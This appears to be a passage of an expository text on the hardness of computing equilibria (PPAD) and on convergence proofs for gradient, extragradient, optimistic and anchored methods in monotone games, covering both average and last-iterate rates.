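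NP-hardness is a poor measure of this difficulty, because an equilibrium always exists and there is no yes-or-no question to decide. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined a more suitable class, PPAD, based on the end-of-line problem. The problem uses a directed graph whose 2ⁿ nodes are the strings of n bits. Every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The graph is specified by two small circuits. For any node, one computes the candidate for the next node and the other computes the candidate for the previous one. Given one node where a line begins, the task is to find any other node where a line begins or ends.

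Such a node must exist, since the line that begins at the known node has to stop somewhere. We can find it by following the line, but the line may have exponentially many nodes, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known. PPAD is the class of search problems that can be efficiently translated into end-of-line problems. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

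Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is in PPAD because a classical proof of the theorem finds one by following a path. The proof divides a large triangle into many small ones and gives each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which the map moves it. In a small triangle with all three colours, the map moves nearby corners in conflicting directions, so by continuity it can move them only slightly, and the triangle contains an approximate fixed point. An edge with one red and one blue corner is called a door. A small triangle has two doors if its corners are only red and blue, one door if it has all three colours, and none otherwise. A path that enters through an outside door therefore never has a choice of exit, and it either stops in a three-coloured triangle or leaves through another outside door. The colouring rule makes the number of outside doors odd, so at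 least one path must end inside.

In general, equilibria are no easier to find than fixed points. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for finite games with three or more players. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved the same for two-player general-sum games, in which the payoffs need not add up to zero. Both papers appeared in final form in 2009. The proofs construct games in which the players' probabilities simulate the arithmetic of a given continuous map, so any equilibrium yields a fixed point of the map.

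F is linear for two-player games, so these results show that VIs are hard even for linear operators. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, prove that finding approximate solutions of VIs is PPAD-complete in a general setting. Membership in PPAD is the harder half of the proof. These results concern the worst case, and some non-monotone games have equilibria that are easy to find. In the coordination game, for example, two can be found by inspection.

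Stronger convexity in each player's own strategy does not remove the hardness. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (2022) proves that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if every payoff is a strongly concave polynomial of constant degree and every strategy set is a box. Strong concavity makes the diagonal blocks of the Jacobian of the players' loss gradients positive definite, but it does not restrict the off-diagonal blocks, which describe the interaction between players. In convex-concave zero-sum games, these off-diagonal blocks cancel in the symmetric part of the Jacobian. Zero-sum games without convex-concave structure can also be hard, but this was proved for players with independent constraints only in 2026.

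## Convergence proofs for average play in monotone games

A natural way to look for an equilibrium is to have all players repeatedly take gradient steps at the same time. If F is strongly monotone, this process converges to the equilibrium. If F is only monotone, as in matching pennies, the players can circle the equilibrium forever or move further away with every step. Their average play can still converge, and a small change to the gradient step makes the average converge faster.

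### Gradient steps when F is strongly monotone

Write zₖ for the profile of all players' strategies after k steps. A projected gradient step with step size η > 0 is

zₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ − ηF(zₖ)).

As in the existence proof, a solution z* of the VI is a fixed point of this map, and projection never increases distances. Therefore

‖zₖ₊₁ − z*‖² ≤ ‖zₖ − z*‖² − 2η(F(zₖ) − F(z*))·(zₖ − z*) + η²‖F(zₖ) − F(z*)‖².

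Strong monotonicity makes the middle term at most −2ημ‖zₖ − z*‖², and the Lipschitz condition makes the last term at most η²L²‖zₖ − z*‖². Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L². This factor is smallest at η = μ/L², where it equals 1 − μ²/L².

In the Cournot duopoly, μ = 1 and L = 3, so the step size is 1/9 and the factor is 8/9. If both firms start with no output, each firm's output rises to 10 units, then to about 16.7, then to about 21.1, and converges to 30. This convergence is faster than the bound, which must hold for every starting point.

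The bound is exact for some games, such as the unconstrained game f(x, y) = ½μx² + bxy − ½μy². Here F(x, y) = (μx + by, μy − bx) and L² = μ² + b², and each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − 2ημ + η²L². When the interaction b is large compared with μ, the number of steps needed grows with (L/μ)².

Minimising a strongly convex function is easier. Wadia and colleagues explain that the factor improves to 1 − μ/α if F is co-coercive, meaning that (F(z) − F(z'))·(z − z') ≥ (1/α)‖F(z) − F(z')‖² for all pairs. The gradient of a convex function satisfies this with α = L. The Cournot operator is such a gradient, so its factor improves to 2/3 with a step size of 1/3. The example above needs α = L²/μ, which gives the slower factor again, although Wadia and colleagues write that α = L works for every strongly monotone Lipschitz operator.

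### Cycling when F is only monotone

If μ = 0, the middle term in the proof may vanish, and then nothing offsets the last term. The simplest example is f(x, y) = xy on the whole plane, where F(x, y) = (y, −x) and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). A gradient step leads from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), and

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Play spirals outward. With step size η = 0.5, the squared distance to the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.25 per step. A smaller η slows the growth but does not stop it. Even if the players reduce their step sizes over time, they never get closer to the equilibrium than they started.

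In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players follow the differential equations x′(t) = −y and y′(t) = x. The derivative of x² + y² is then −2xy + 2xy = 0, so they move around a circle.

Learning rules other than gradient steps can also cycle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a large family of learning rules for finite games in continuous time. Each player keeps a running total of what every pure strategy would have earned, and plays the mixed strategy that maximises the expected total minus a convex penalty. If the penalty is the negative entropy, the rule is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of strategies that have done well. A squared-length penalty gives a version of projected gradient play. They proved that in a two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium,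 one that uses every pure strategy, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it started infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

The proof relies on two properties of the dynamics. First, the payoffs of a player's pure strategies do not depend on that player's own mixed strategy. The flow therefore preserves volume in the space of payoff differences, so a region of starting points cannot shrink to a point. Second, a certain function of the running totals stays constant, which keeps the payoff differences bounded. For f = xy with a squared-length penalty, this function is half the squared distance to the equilibrium. By a theorem of Poincaré, a flow that preserves volume and stays bounded keeps returning to where it began.

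If the game has no interior equilibrium, players gradually stop using the pure strategies that appear in no equilibrium, but they may keep cycling among the rest. Their strategies converge if the game has only one equilibrium and it is pure.

### The proximal point and extragradient methods

On f = xy, a gradient step starts along the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium, so it ends outside the circle. The proximal point method avoids this by using the gradient at the end of the step:

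zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ₊₁).

Bernard Martinet introduced the method in 1970 and Rockafellar studied it in 1976. To see why it works for any monotone F, rewrite the step as zₖ = zₖ₊₁ + ηF(zₖ₊₁) and expand:

‖zₖ − z*‖² = ‖zₖ₊₁ − z*‖² + 2ηF(zₖ₊₁)·(zₖ₊₁ − z*) + η²‖F(zₖ₊₁)‖².

Monotonicity makes the middle term nonnegative, so the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at every step until F is zero. The proof holds for every η > 0 without a Lipschitz condition.

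The unknown zₖ₊₁ appears on both sides of the update, so each step is itself an equilibrium problem, for the operator F(z) + (z − zₖ)/η. This operator is strongly monotone, so the new problem is easier than the original one, but solving it at every step can take a lot of computation.

The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, replaces the unknown end point with a guess. The players first take a trial step to a point wₖ, and then update from the original point with the gradient at the trial point:

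wₖ = Π(zₖ − ηF(zₖ)),

zₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ − ηF(wₖ)).

Without constraints, the trial point differs from the proximal end point p by η‖F(p) − F(zₖ)‖, which is at most η²L‖F(p)‖. The extragradient update therefore differs from p by at most η³L²‖F(p)‖, while a plain gradient step can be off by η²L‖F(p)‖. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, use this closeness to derive the convergence of extragradient from that of the proximal point method.

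On f = xy, one extragradient step moves (x, y) to ((1 − η²)x − ηy, (1 − η²)y + ηx). This multiplies the squared distance to the origin by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever η < 1. The table compares the three methods from a starting point at distance 1.

| Method | Factor per step | Factor at η = 0.5 | Squared distance after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 1 + η² | 1.25 | 86.7 |
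| Proximal point | 1/(1 + η²) | 0.8 | 0.012 |
| Extragradient | 1 − η² + η⁴ | 0.8125 | 0.016 |

Extragradient also helps when F is strongly monotone but L/μ is large. Wadia and colleagues prove that with step size 1/(2(L + μ)), each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − μ/(4L). When L/μ = 100, this bound is 1 − 1/400, compared with 1 − 1/10,000 for plain gradient steps. In the Cournot duopoly, where L/μ is 3, plain gradient steps have the better bound.

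### Popov's optimistic method

Extragradient needs two gradients per step, one of them at a trial point. This doubles the cost, and it does not suit players who learn by playing a game repeatedly, since they only observe the gradient at the profile they actually play. Leonid Popov's method of 1980 solves both problems by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, write it as

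wₖ = zₖ − ηF(wₖ₋₁),

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(wₖ).

Eliminating zₖ leaves a rule for the points wₖ alone:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − 2ηF(wₖ) + ηF(wₖ₋₁).

The players take a double step along the current gradient and then undo a single step along the previous one. This amounts to assuming that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time, which is why the method is now usually called optimistic gradient.

On f = xy with η < ½, the squared distance eventually shrinks by a factor of (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 per step. At η = 0.4 this is 0.8, compared with about 0.87 for extragradient, which uses twice as many gradients per step.

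### Regret and average play

Regret measures how much better a player could have done with one fixed strategy. After K rounds of a zero-sum game in which the players chose (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K), the regrets of the minimiser and the maximiser are

R₁ = Σₖ f(xₖ, yₖ) − min over x of Σₖ f(x, yₖ),

R₂ = max over y of Σₖ f(xₖ, y) − Σₖ f(xₖ, yₖ).

Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the strategies played. The duality gap at (x̄, ȳ) is the sum of the gains each player could make by switching alone to a best response. It equals the maximum of f(x̄, y) − f(x, ȳ) over all x and y. If f is convex-concave, this gap is at most (R₁ + R₂)/K.

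To prove it, fix any x and y. Convexity in the first argument gives f(x̄, y) ≤ (1/K)Σₖ f(xₖ, y), and concavity in the second gives f(x, ȳ) ≥ (1/K)Σₖ f(x, yₖ). Subtract the second from the first, and then add and subtract f(xₖ, yₖ):

f(x̄, y) − f(x, ȳ) ≤ (1/K)Σₖ [f(xₖ, y) − f(xₖ, yₖ)] + (1/K)Σₖ [f(xₖ, yₖ) − f(x, yₖ)].

The first sum is at most R₂ and the second at most R₁, whatever x and y are.

The proof does not use gradients, and the players' strategies may come from any source. The play itself need not converge. On f = xy in continuous time, if the players circle the equilibrium at distance r, their average is within 2r/t of it after time t. Mertikopoulos and colleagues likewise show that, under the learning rules they study, each player's average regret is at most a constant divided by t, even though the play keeps returning to where it started.

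The argument depends on the game being zero-sum. In the coordination game, suppose both players choose heads in three quarters of the rounds and both choose tails in the rest. They match every time, so neither has any regret. But their average strategies, heads with probability ¾ each, are not an equilibrium, because each player would then do better by always choosing heads. In general games, low regret for every player guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over strategies.

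The argument extends to n players under the assumptions of Jelassi and colleagues given earlier. Convexity of the summed losses gives an upper bound on the players' total loss at the average profile, and concavity of each player's loss in the other players' strategies gives a lower bound on the loss that player could reach by deviating. The total gain available from deviations is then again at most the sum of the average regrets. The Cournot duopoly meets these assumptions although it is not zero-sum.

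### Rates for averages

To bound the regrets, replace f by its tangents. Convexity and concavity imply that R₁ + R₂ is at most the maximum, over all profiles u in X, of

Σₖ F(zₖ)·(zₖ − u).

So it is enough to bound this sum. Suppose that every point of X lies within distance D of the starting profile, and that F never has length above G. For projected gradient steps, the expansion used in the contraction proof, now with u in place of z*, gives

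2ηF(zₖ)·(zₖ − u) ≤ ‖zₖ − u‖² − ‖zₖ₊₁ − u‖² + η²G².

When we add this up over K steps, all the distances cancel except the first and last. The sum of the products is at most D²/(2η) + ηKG²/2, which equals DG√K for η = D/(G√K). Dividing by K bounds the duality gap by DG/√K. So on a bounded set, the averages of gradient play converge even though the play itself may cycle. The step size has to shrink as the number of steps grows, because with a fixed η the bound never falls below ηG²/2.

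For extragradient, the sum runs over the trial points wₖ. Leave out the projections for simplicity and expand again:

‖zₖ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖zₖ − u‖² − 2ηF(wₖ)·(wₖ − u) − 2ηF(wₖ)·(zₖ − wₖ) + η²‖F(wₖ)‖².

The last two terms together equal ‖zₖ − wₖ − ηF(wₖ)‖² − ‖zₖ − wₖ‖². Since zₖ − wₖ = ηF(zₖ), the first of these squares is η²‖F(zₖ) − F(wₖ)‖², which is at most η²L²‖zₖ − wₖ‖². For η ≤ 1/L the two terms therefore add up to at most 0, and

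2ηF(wₖ)·(wₖ − u) ≤ ‖zₖ − u‖² − ‖zₖ₊₁ − u‖².

The inequality also holds with projections. It does not contain the error term η²G² that appears with gradient steps, so the players can keep the step size at 1/L. The duality gap of the average trial point is then at most LD²/(2K).

For matching pennies, L = 4, G = √8 and D is at most √2, so the bounds are 4/√K for gradient steps and 4/K for extragradient. Reaching a duality gap of 0.01 takes up to 160,000 gradient steps or 400 extragradient steps.

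Arkadi Nemirovski first proved the 1/K rate for extragradient in 2004, for bounded sets. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, proved it for both extragradient and optimistic gradient on the whole space. The ordinary duality gap can be infinite there. For example, when f = xy, the maximiser can gain without limit unless x̄ = 0. Mokhtari et al. therefore measure the gap using only deviations within a ball around the equilibrium, which they show the players never leave.

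The table lists what each proof requires beyond a convex-concave f with continuous gradients. In the last row, d is the distance from the starting profile to an equilibrium.

| Method | Condition on F | Strategy set | Step size | Bound on the gap of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | length at most G | bounded | D/(G√K) | DG/√K |
| Proximal point | none | bounded | any η > 0 | D²/(2ηK) |
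| Extragradient | Lipschitz | bounded | 1/L | LD²/(2K) |
| Optimistic gradient | Lipschitz | whole space, with an equilibrium | 1/(2L) | 9Ld²/K, within the ball |

For a monotone game outside the assumptions of Jelassi and colleagues, the averaging argument gives a weaker guarantee. Monotonicity implies F(u)·(w̄ − u) ≤ (1/K)Σₖ F(wₖ)·(wₖ − u), where w̄ is the average of the trial points wₖ, so w̄ solves the Minty VI up to an error ε of order 1/K. Applying this inequality at points u close to w̄ and using the Lipschitz condition bounds what the players could gain by deviating from w̄. This bound is proportional to √ε, so it falls only as 1/√K.

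Noise also slows convergence. If the players see only unbiased estimates of their gradients, the error bound that Jelassi and colleagues quote for averaged extragradient has an extra term proportional to the size of the noise and to 1/√K. The averages still converge, but Sohrabi and colleagues note that the play itself may not, even in simple monotone games.

The faster rate depends on both players using a suitable method. Gradient steps guarantee a player an average regret of order at most 1/√K against any opponent, and no learning rule can guarantee a better order. When both players use an optimistic method, each faces an opponent whose strategy changes little between rounds, and their total regret stays below a constant however long they play.

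*Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) shows that regret can stay constant even when strategies change abruptly. It proves this for optimistic fictitious play in zero-sum games with two strategies per player and a unique interior equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best reply to the opponent's past play, and the optimistic version counts the latest round twice. If players use ordinary fictitious play but take turns updating, regret in matching pennies grows at least in proportion to √K from nearly all starting points.

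### Mirror-prox

The constants D and L depend on how we measure distance, and straight-line distance is a poor choice for mixed strategies over many options. Nemirovski's mirror-prox method generalises extragradient by replacing half the squared distance with a Bregman divergence,

D_h(z, z') = h(z) − h(z') − ∇h(z')·(z − z'),

where h is a strongly convex function. Each half of the step minimises ηF·z + D_h(z, zₖ) over X, with F evaluated first at zₖ and then at wₖ. If h(z) = ½‖z‖², this is the extragradient method. If h is the negative entropy, each player multiplies the probability of every pure strategy by exp(−η × its current loss) and rescales the results to add up to one.

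The same proof gives a 1/K rate, with D_h(u, z₁) in place of ½‖z₁ − u‖² and L measured in the norm that matches h. Suppose each player has 1,000 pure strategies, all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and both players start by giving every strategy the same probability. For the entropy version, L is at most 1 and the divergence is at most 2 ln 1,000, so the duality gap is at most 13.8/K. For ordinary extragradient, L can be as large as 1,000, and the bound can be close to 1,000/K.

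### The lower bound

In smooth convex minimisation, accelerated gradient methods reduce the error at a rate of 1/K². No method that uses only gradients can do this for all convex-concave games. Ouyang and Xu (2018), in *Lower complexity bounds of first-order methods for convex-concave bilinear saddle-point problems*, consider games where the interaction between the players is a term y·Ax, and where each player's strategy set is a ball, with radii R₁ and R₂. A method may ask for gradients at any points it chooses and may combine the answers in any way. For every such method and every number of queries t, there is a game in which the duality gap after t queries is still at least

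0.85‖A‖R₁R₂/(4t + 9),

where ‖A‖ is the most by which A can stretch a vector. For balls of equal size and a game dominated by the interaction term, this is within a factor of about ten of the upper bound for extragradient. So the 1/K rate is optimal up to a constant. *On Lower Iteration Complexity Bounds for the Saddle Point Problems* (2019) reaches bounds of this kind by another route, starting from hard games that are strongly convex-strongly concave and rescaling them.

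The lower bound applies only when t is less than about a quarter of the number of coordinates in the maximiser's strategy, so it concerns games that are large relative to the number of steps the players can take. The hard game may depend on t, so the bound does not rule out faster convergence on a particular game. For example, extragradient converges geometrically on f = xy. The bound also does not apply to methods that work with the whole matrix A, such as linear programming for finite zero-sum games.

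## Convergence proofs for the last iterate

The 1/K rate for extragradient applies to the average of the profiles over the run. The last iterate, the profile the players hold when they stop, also converges, but in the worst case its duality gap falls only as 1/√K. Adding a weak pull towards the starting point restores the 1/K rate for the last iterate. The last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges too, but no single rate holds for all games, even those with two strategies per player.

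### Why the average may not be usable

A player who chooses probabilities or quantities can average past strategies by averaging the numbers, but averaging the weights of neural networks does not generally average the strategies they represent. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and turns an input t into the output abt. The weights (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both give the output 2t, but their average, (0, 0), always gives 0. To play the true average strategy, the player would have to store every past network and pick one at random for each game.

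Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) motivate *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The loss is not convex-concave in the networks' weights, so there are few guarantees for the averaged weights, but the last iterate usually performs reasonably well in practice.

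Averages can also misrepresent what agents do. In the optimistic fictitious play that Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied, each player of matching pennies always chooses heads or tails outright rather than randomizing. The average play approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/K, but the duality gap of the actual play is 2 in every round, the largest possible value.

### The last iterate of extragradient

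Without constraints, an equilibrium is a point where F is zero, so the length of F measures how far the players are from solving the game. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, prefer this measure because it is easier to observe than the duality gap and still makes sense when the game is not convex-concave. It also bounds the gap. For a profile z = (x, y) and any deviations u and v, the tangent inequalities give

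f(x, v) − f(u, y) ≤ F(z)·(z − (u, v)) ≤ ‖F(z)‖ ‖z − (u, v)‖.

If the deviations stay within a distance D of z, the gap is at most D‖F(z)‖. Many papers state their rates for ‖F‖², and a rate of 1/K for the square implies a rate of 1/√K for the gap.

Korpelevich had already proved that the last iterate of extragradient converges, but without a rate. Golowich and colleagues proved the first rate for general convex-concave games. They showed that both the gap and ‖F‖ decrease at a rate of 1/√K if F and its Jacobian are Lipschitz. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, then proved the same rate without assuming that the Jacobian is Lipschitz.

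There is a short proof. Write a, b and c for F at the current profile zₖ, the trial point wₖ and the new profile zₖ₊₁. Since zₖ − zₖ₊₁ = ηb and zₖ₊₁ − wₖ = η(a − b), monotonicity and the Lipschitz condition give

(a − c)·b ≥ 0 and ‖b − c‖² ≤ η²L²‖a − b‖².

Expand the left side of the Lipschitz inequality and replace b·c by the larger a·b:

‖c‖² ≤ 2a·b − ‖b‖² + η²L²‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − (1 − η²L²)‖a − b‖².

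For η ≤ 1/L, the length of F therefore never increases from one step to the next. The expansion behind the 1/K rate for averages also gives

‖zₖ₊₁ − z*‖² ≤ ‖zₖ − z*‖² − η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(zₖ)‖².

Let d be the distance from the starting profile z₀ to an equilibrium. Adding up the steps shows that the sum of all the ‖F(zₖ)‖² is at most d²/(η²(1 − η²L²)). The last term is the smallest, so it is at most the average, and η = 1/(√2·L) gives

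‖F(z_K)‖² ≤ 4L²d²/K.

With constraints, F need not be zero at an equilibrium, so the tangent residual usually replaces ‖F‖. It is the smallest length of F(z) + c over all vectors c with c·(z' − z) ≤ 0 for every z' in X. In the interior of X, only c = 0 qualifies. On the boundary, c can cancel the part of −F that points out of the set. The residual bounds the gap just as ‖F‖ does. Yang Cai, Argyris Oikonomou and Weiqiang Zheng proved in 2022 that the residual falls as 1/√K for constrained extragradient and optimistic gradient, according to *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026).

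The last iterate converges more slowly than the average, as the game f(x, y) = sxy shows when s is small. Suppose the players use η = ½, a step size suited to games with L = 1. If s = 2/√K, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1 − 1/K, so after K steps the players are still at 61% of their original distance. The length of F is then about 1.2/√K times the original distance. The players have also rotated about √K radians around the equilibrium, so positions on opposite sides largely cancel in the average. The average is therefore within order 1/√K of the equilibrium, and its gap, which carries another factor of s, is of order 1/K.

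The game in this example changes with K, but extragradient converges geometrically on any fixed game of this form. Golowich and colleagues proved that 1/√K is the best possible worst-case rate for the last iterate of a broad class of methods that compute each profile from the previous one by a fixed rule. This class excludes averaging and any method that uses its starting point in later updates.

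### Regularisation and its bias

The last iterate converges geometrically when the operator is strongly monotone, and adding a quadratic penalty makes any monotone game strongly monotone. Here it helps to centre the penalty on each player's starting strategy z₀ᵢ. Adding ½μ‖zᵢ − z₀ᵢ‖² to each player's loss changes the operator from F(z) to F(z) + μ(z − z₀). Some trained game-playing systems use penalties of this kind.

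Regularisation biases the solution towards the starting point z₀. Without constraints, the regularised game has its equilibrium z_μ where F(z_μ) = μ(z₀ − z_μ). Monotonicity implies that z_μ is no further from z₀ than the true equilibrium, which is at distance d, so ‖F(z_μ)‖ ≤ μd. For f = xy and a start at (1, 0), the regularised equilibrium is at distance μ/√(1 + μ²) from the true equilibrium at the origin, or about 0.1 for μ = 0.1.

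To make ‖F‖ as small as ε, the players therefore need μ of about ε/d. Convergence slows as μ shrinks, and with this μ the plain gradient method needs about (Ld/ε)² steps and extragradient about Ld/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yoon and Ryu credit Jelena Diakonikolas with a regularisation method from 2020 that is optimal up to logarithmic factors. But with a fixed μ, the players have to choose their accuracy in advance, because further steps only bring them closer to the biased equilibrium.

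### Anchoring

The players can avoid this choice by reducing μ as they go. A gradient step on the regularised operator, with step size αₖ and penalty weight μₖ, is

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − αₖ(F(zₖ) + μₖ(zₖ − z₀)).

Put βₖ = αₖμₖ and rearrange:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − αₖF(zₖ) + βₖ(z₀ − zₖ).

This is anchored gradient descent. The starting profile is the anchor, and βₖ is the strength of the pull towards it. The idea comes from a fixed-point method Benjamin Halpern published in 1967, which Ernest Ryu, Kun Yuan and Wotao Yin applied to gradient steps in 2019. Sohrabi and colleagues compare it to weight decay, the common machine learning practice of pulling a network's weights towards zero. Anchoring pulls towards the starting profile instead, and the bias this causes eventually disappears because βₖ fades.

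The game f = xy shows why the pull damps rotation. Without the anchor, a gradient step adds a move perpendicular to the current position, which multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + α². With the anchor, the step first shrinks the current position by a factor of 1 − β. Apart from the constant term βz₀, it multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − β)² + α²,

which is below 1 if β is a little more than α²/2. The constant term shifts the point towards which the players spiral, and that shift is the bias μ = β/α. Since β must exceed α²/2, μ must exceed α/2, so the bias can vanish only if the step size shrinks too.

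Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, use

αₖ = 1/(L√(k + γ)) and βₖ = γ/(k + γ), with γ ≥ 2.

The penalty weight is then γL/√(k + γ), and they prove that ‖F(zₖ)‖² falls as 1/k. Ryu, Yuan and Yin had proved only rates of 1/k^(2−2p) with p > ½ and left open whether 1/k was possible. An AI agent at Google DeepMind found the new proof on its own and wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

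The earlier analysis used a differential equation, while the new one follows the steps directly. It first shows that the players never get further than √12·d from the equilibrium. It then compares successive moves. Each move is shorter than the last by a factor of at most 1 − 1.15/(k + 1 + γ), apart from an error of order 1/(k + γ)², so the length of a move is at most E/(k + γ) for some constant E. Finally, solving the update for F gives

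F(zₖ) = (zₖ − zₖ₊₁)/αₖ + μₖ(z₀ − zₖ),

and both terms on the right are of order 1/√k.

Cai and Zheng extended the result to constrained games within the same month by projecting each anchored step back onto X. The projection changes the step by some vector, and dividing that vector by αₖ gives a vector c of the kind used in the tangent residual. The rest of the proof works with small changes once F(zₖ) + c replaces F(zₖ).

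Anchoring does better when combined with extragradient, which tolerates a constant step size. The pull can then be much weaker. Yoon and Ryu's method is

wₖ = zₖ + βₖ(z₀ − zₖ) − ηF(zₖ),

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + βₖ(z₀ − zₖ) − ηF(wₖ),

with βₖ = 1/(k + 2). The penalty weight βₖ/η now shrinks as 1/k instead of 1/√k, and ‖F(zₖ)‖² falls as 1/k². They prove this for the constant step η = 1/(8L), and with a better constant for a step that decreases slowly from 0.618/L towards 0.437/L.

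For the decreasing step ηₖ, the proof tracks the quantity

Vₖ = ½ηₖ(k + 1)(k + 2)‖F(zₖ)‖² + (k + 1)F(zₖ)·(zₖ − z₀),

which never increases. By monotonicity, F(zₖ)·(zₖ − z*) ≥ 0, so F(zₖ)·(zₖ − z₀) ≥ −d‖F(zₖ)‖. Therefore

½ηₖ(k + 1)(k + 2)‖F(zₖ)‖² ≤ V₀ + (k + 1)d‖F(zₖ)‖.

The left side has a factor that grows as k², while the right side has a factor that grows only as k, so the inequality can hold for large k only if ‖F(zₖ)‖ is at most of order d/(ηₖk).

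Yoon and Ryu also prove a matching lower bound, showing that no deterministic method that computes its steps from past gradients can guarantee a faster rate than L²d²/K² for ‖F‖² in all convex-concave games. The anchored last iterate achieves a gap of order 1/K, the same as the averaged extragradient iterate, so averaging no longer has an advantage. Lee and Kim (2021), in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, reach the same rate with a related method that also covers some non-monotone operators.

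Sohrabi and colleagues combine the anchor with the optimistic method, so each step uses only one gradient. The table compares the bounds proven for unconstrained problems. The last column gives the number of gradients that guarantees ‖F‖ ≤ 0.01 when L = d = 1.

| Method | Gradients per step | Bound on ‖F(z_K)‖² | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | 2 | 4L²d²/K | 80,000 |
| Anchored gradient, γ = 2 | 1 | about 35,000L²d²/K | 350 million |
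| Anchored extragradient | 2 | 27L²d²/((K + 1)(K + 2)) | 1,040 |
| Anchored optimistic gradient | 1 | 264L²d²/(K + 6)² | 1,620 |

The figure for anchored gradient steps is high mostly because the proof is loose. On f = xy, ‖F‖ is close to 2/√K after K steps, so about 40,000 gradients are enough to bring it down to 0.01.

The anchor also helps when players see only noisy gradients, where the last iterates of extragradient and optimistic gradient may fail to converge. In a simplified method by Sohrabi and colleagues, the players first move slightly towards the anchor and then take one gradient step from there. This reduces ‖F‖² at a rate of 1/√K with one noisy gradient per step, even if the noise never fades. Earlier methods for general monotone operators had to average more and more samples per step or periodically recompute accurate gradients.

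### Multiplicative weights and the role of forgetting

For games with many pure strategies, multiplicative weights has better constants than gradient steps, and the average of its optimistic version converges at a rate of 1/K. Its last iterate behaves very differently from that of optimistic gradient. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, show this with a game in which the minimiser picks a row, the maximiser picks a column, and the minimiser's loss is

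| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

for a small δ > 0. Let p be the probability of row 1 and q the probability of column 1. The only equilibrium is p = 1/(1 + δ) and q = 1/(2(1 + δ)), or about 0.990 and 0.495 for δ = 0.01.

Both players start by mixing evenly. Column 2 is then clearly better for the maximiser, so q falls. This makes row 1 better for the minimiser, and p rises past its equilibrium value. Column 1 is now better for the maximiser, but by at most δ per round, so q takes at least order 1/δ rounds to climb back. During those rounds row 1 does better than row 2, and its lead in the minimiser's running total grows to order 1/δ.

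When q passes its equilibrium value, row 2 becomes the better row. But optimistic multiplicative weights sets p from each row's total loss over all past rounds, and row 1's lead takes about another 1/δ rounds to cancel. During those rounds p stays close to 1 and q keeps rising until it is well above ½, where the minimiser could gain a constant amount by switching to row 2. The strategies then move back and start a smaller cycle. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, p came so close to 1 that Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits.

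For every small enough δ, the duality gap is provably still above a fixed constant in some round later than a constant times 1/δ. So for this algorithm, no bound that depends only on the number of strategies and the number of rounds can guarantee a small gap for the last iterate. Optimistic gradient does have such a bound, of order 1/√K after K rounds. When its probability p of playing row 1 reaches 1, the projection discards any further push toward row 1, so p can fall as soon as row 2 becomes better.

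The delay arises because the method does not forget old losses, not because of the choice of penalty. Players who keep running totals face the same delay with a squared-length penalty as with the entropy, whereas optimistic gradient, which uses the same squared length but forgets old losses, avoids it. The proof covers only constant step sizes, but Cai and colleagues expect decreasing steps to worsen the delay, and in their simulations with adaptive steps the players still cycled.

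A player might accept a weaker guarantee than a good last iterate. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) compares the last iterate's gap with the smallest gap in any round and with the average gap over all rounds, which is the expected gap of a randomly chosen round. The table gives bounds that hold uniformly over all two-by-two zero-sum games with payoffs between 0 and 1 and an interior equilibrium.

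| Round | Optimistic gradient | Optimistic multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 1/√K | no bound that tends to 0 |
| Random | 1/√K | 1/log K at best |
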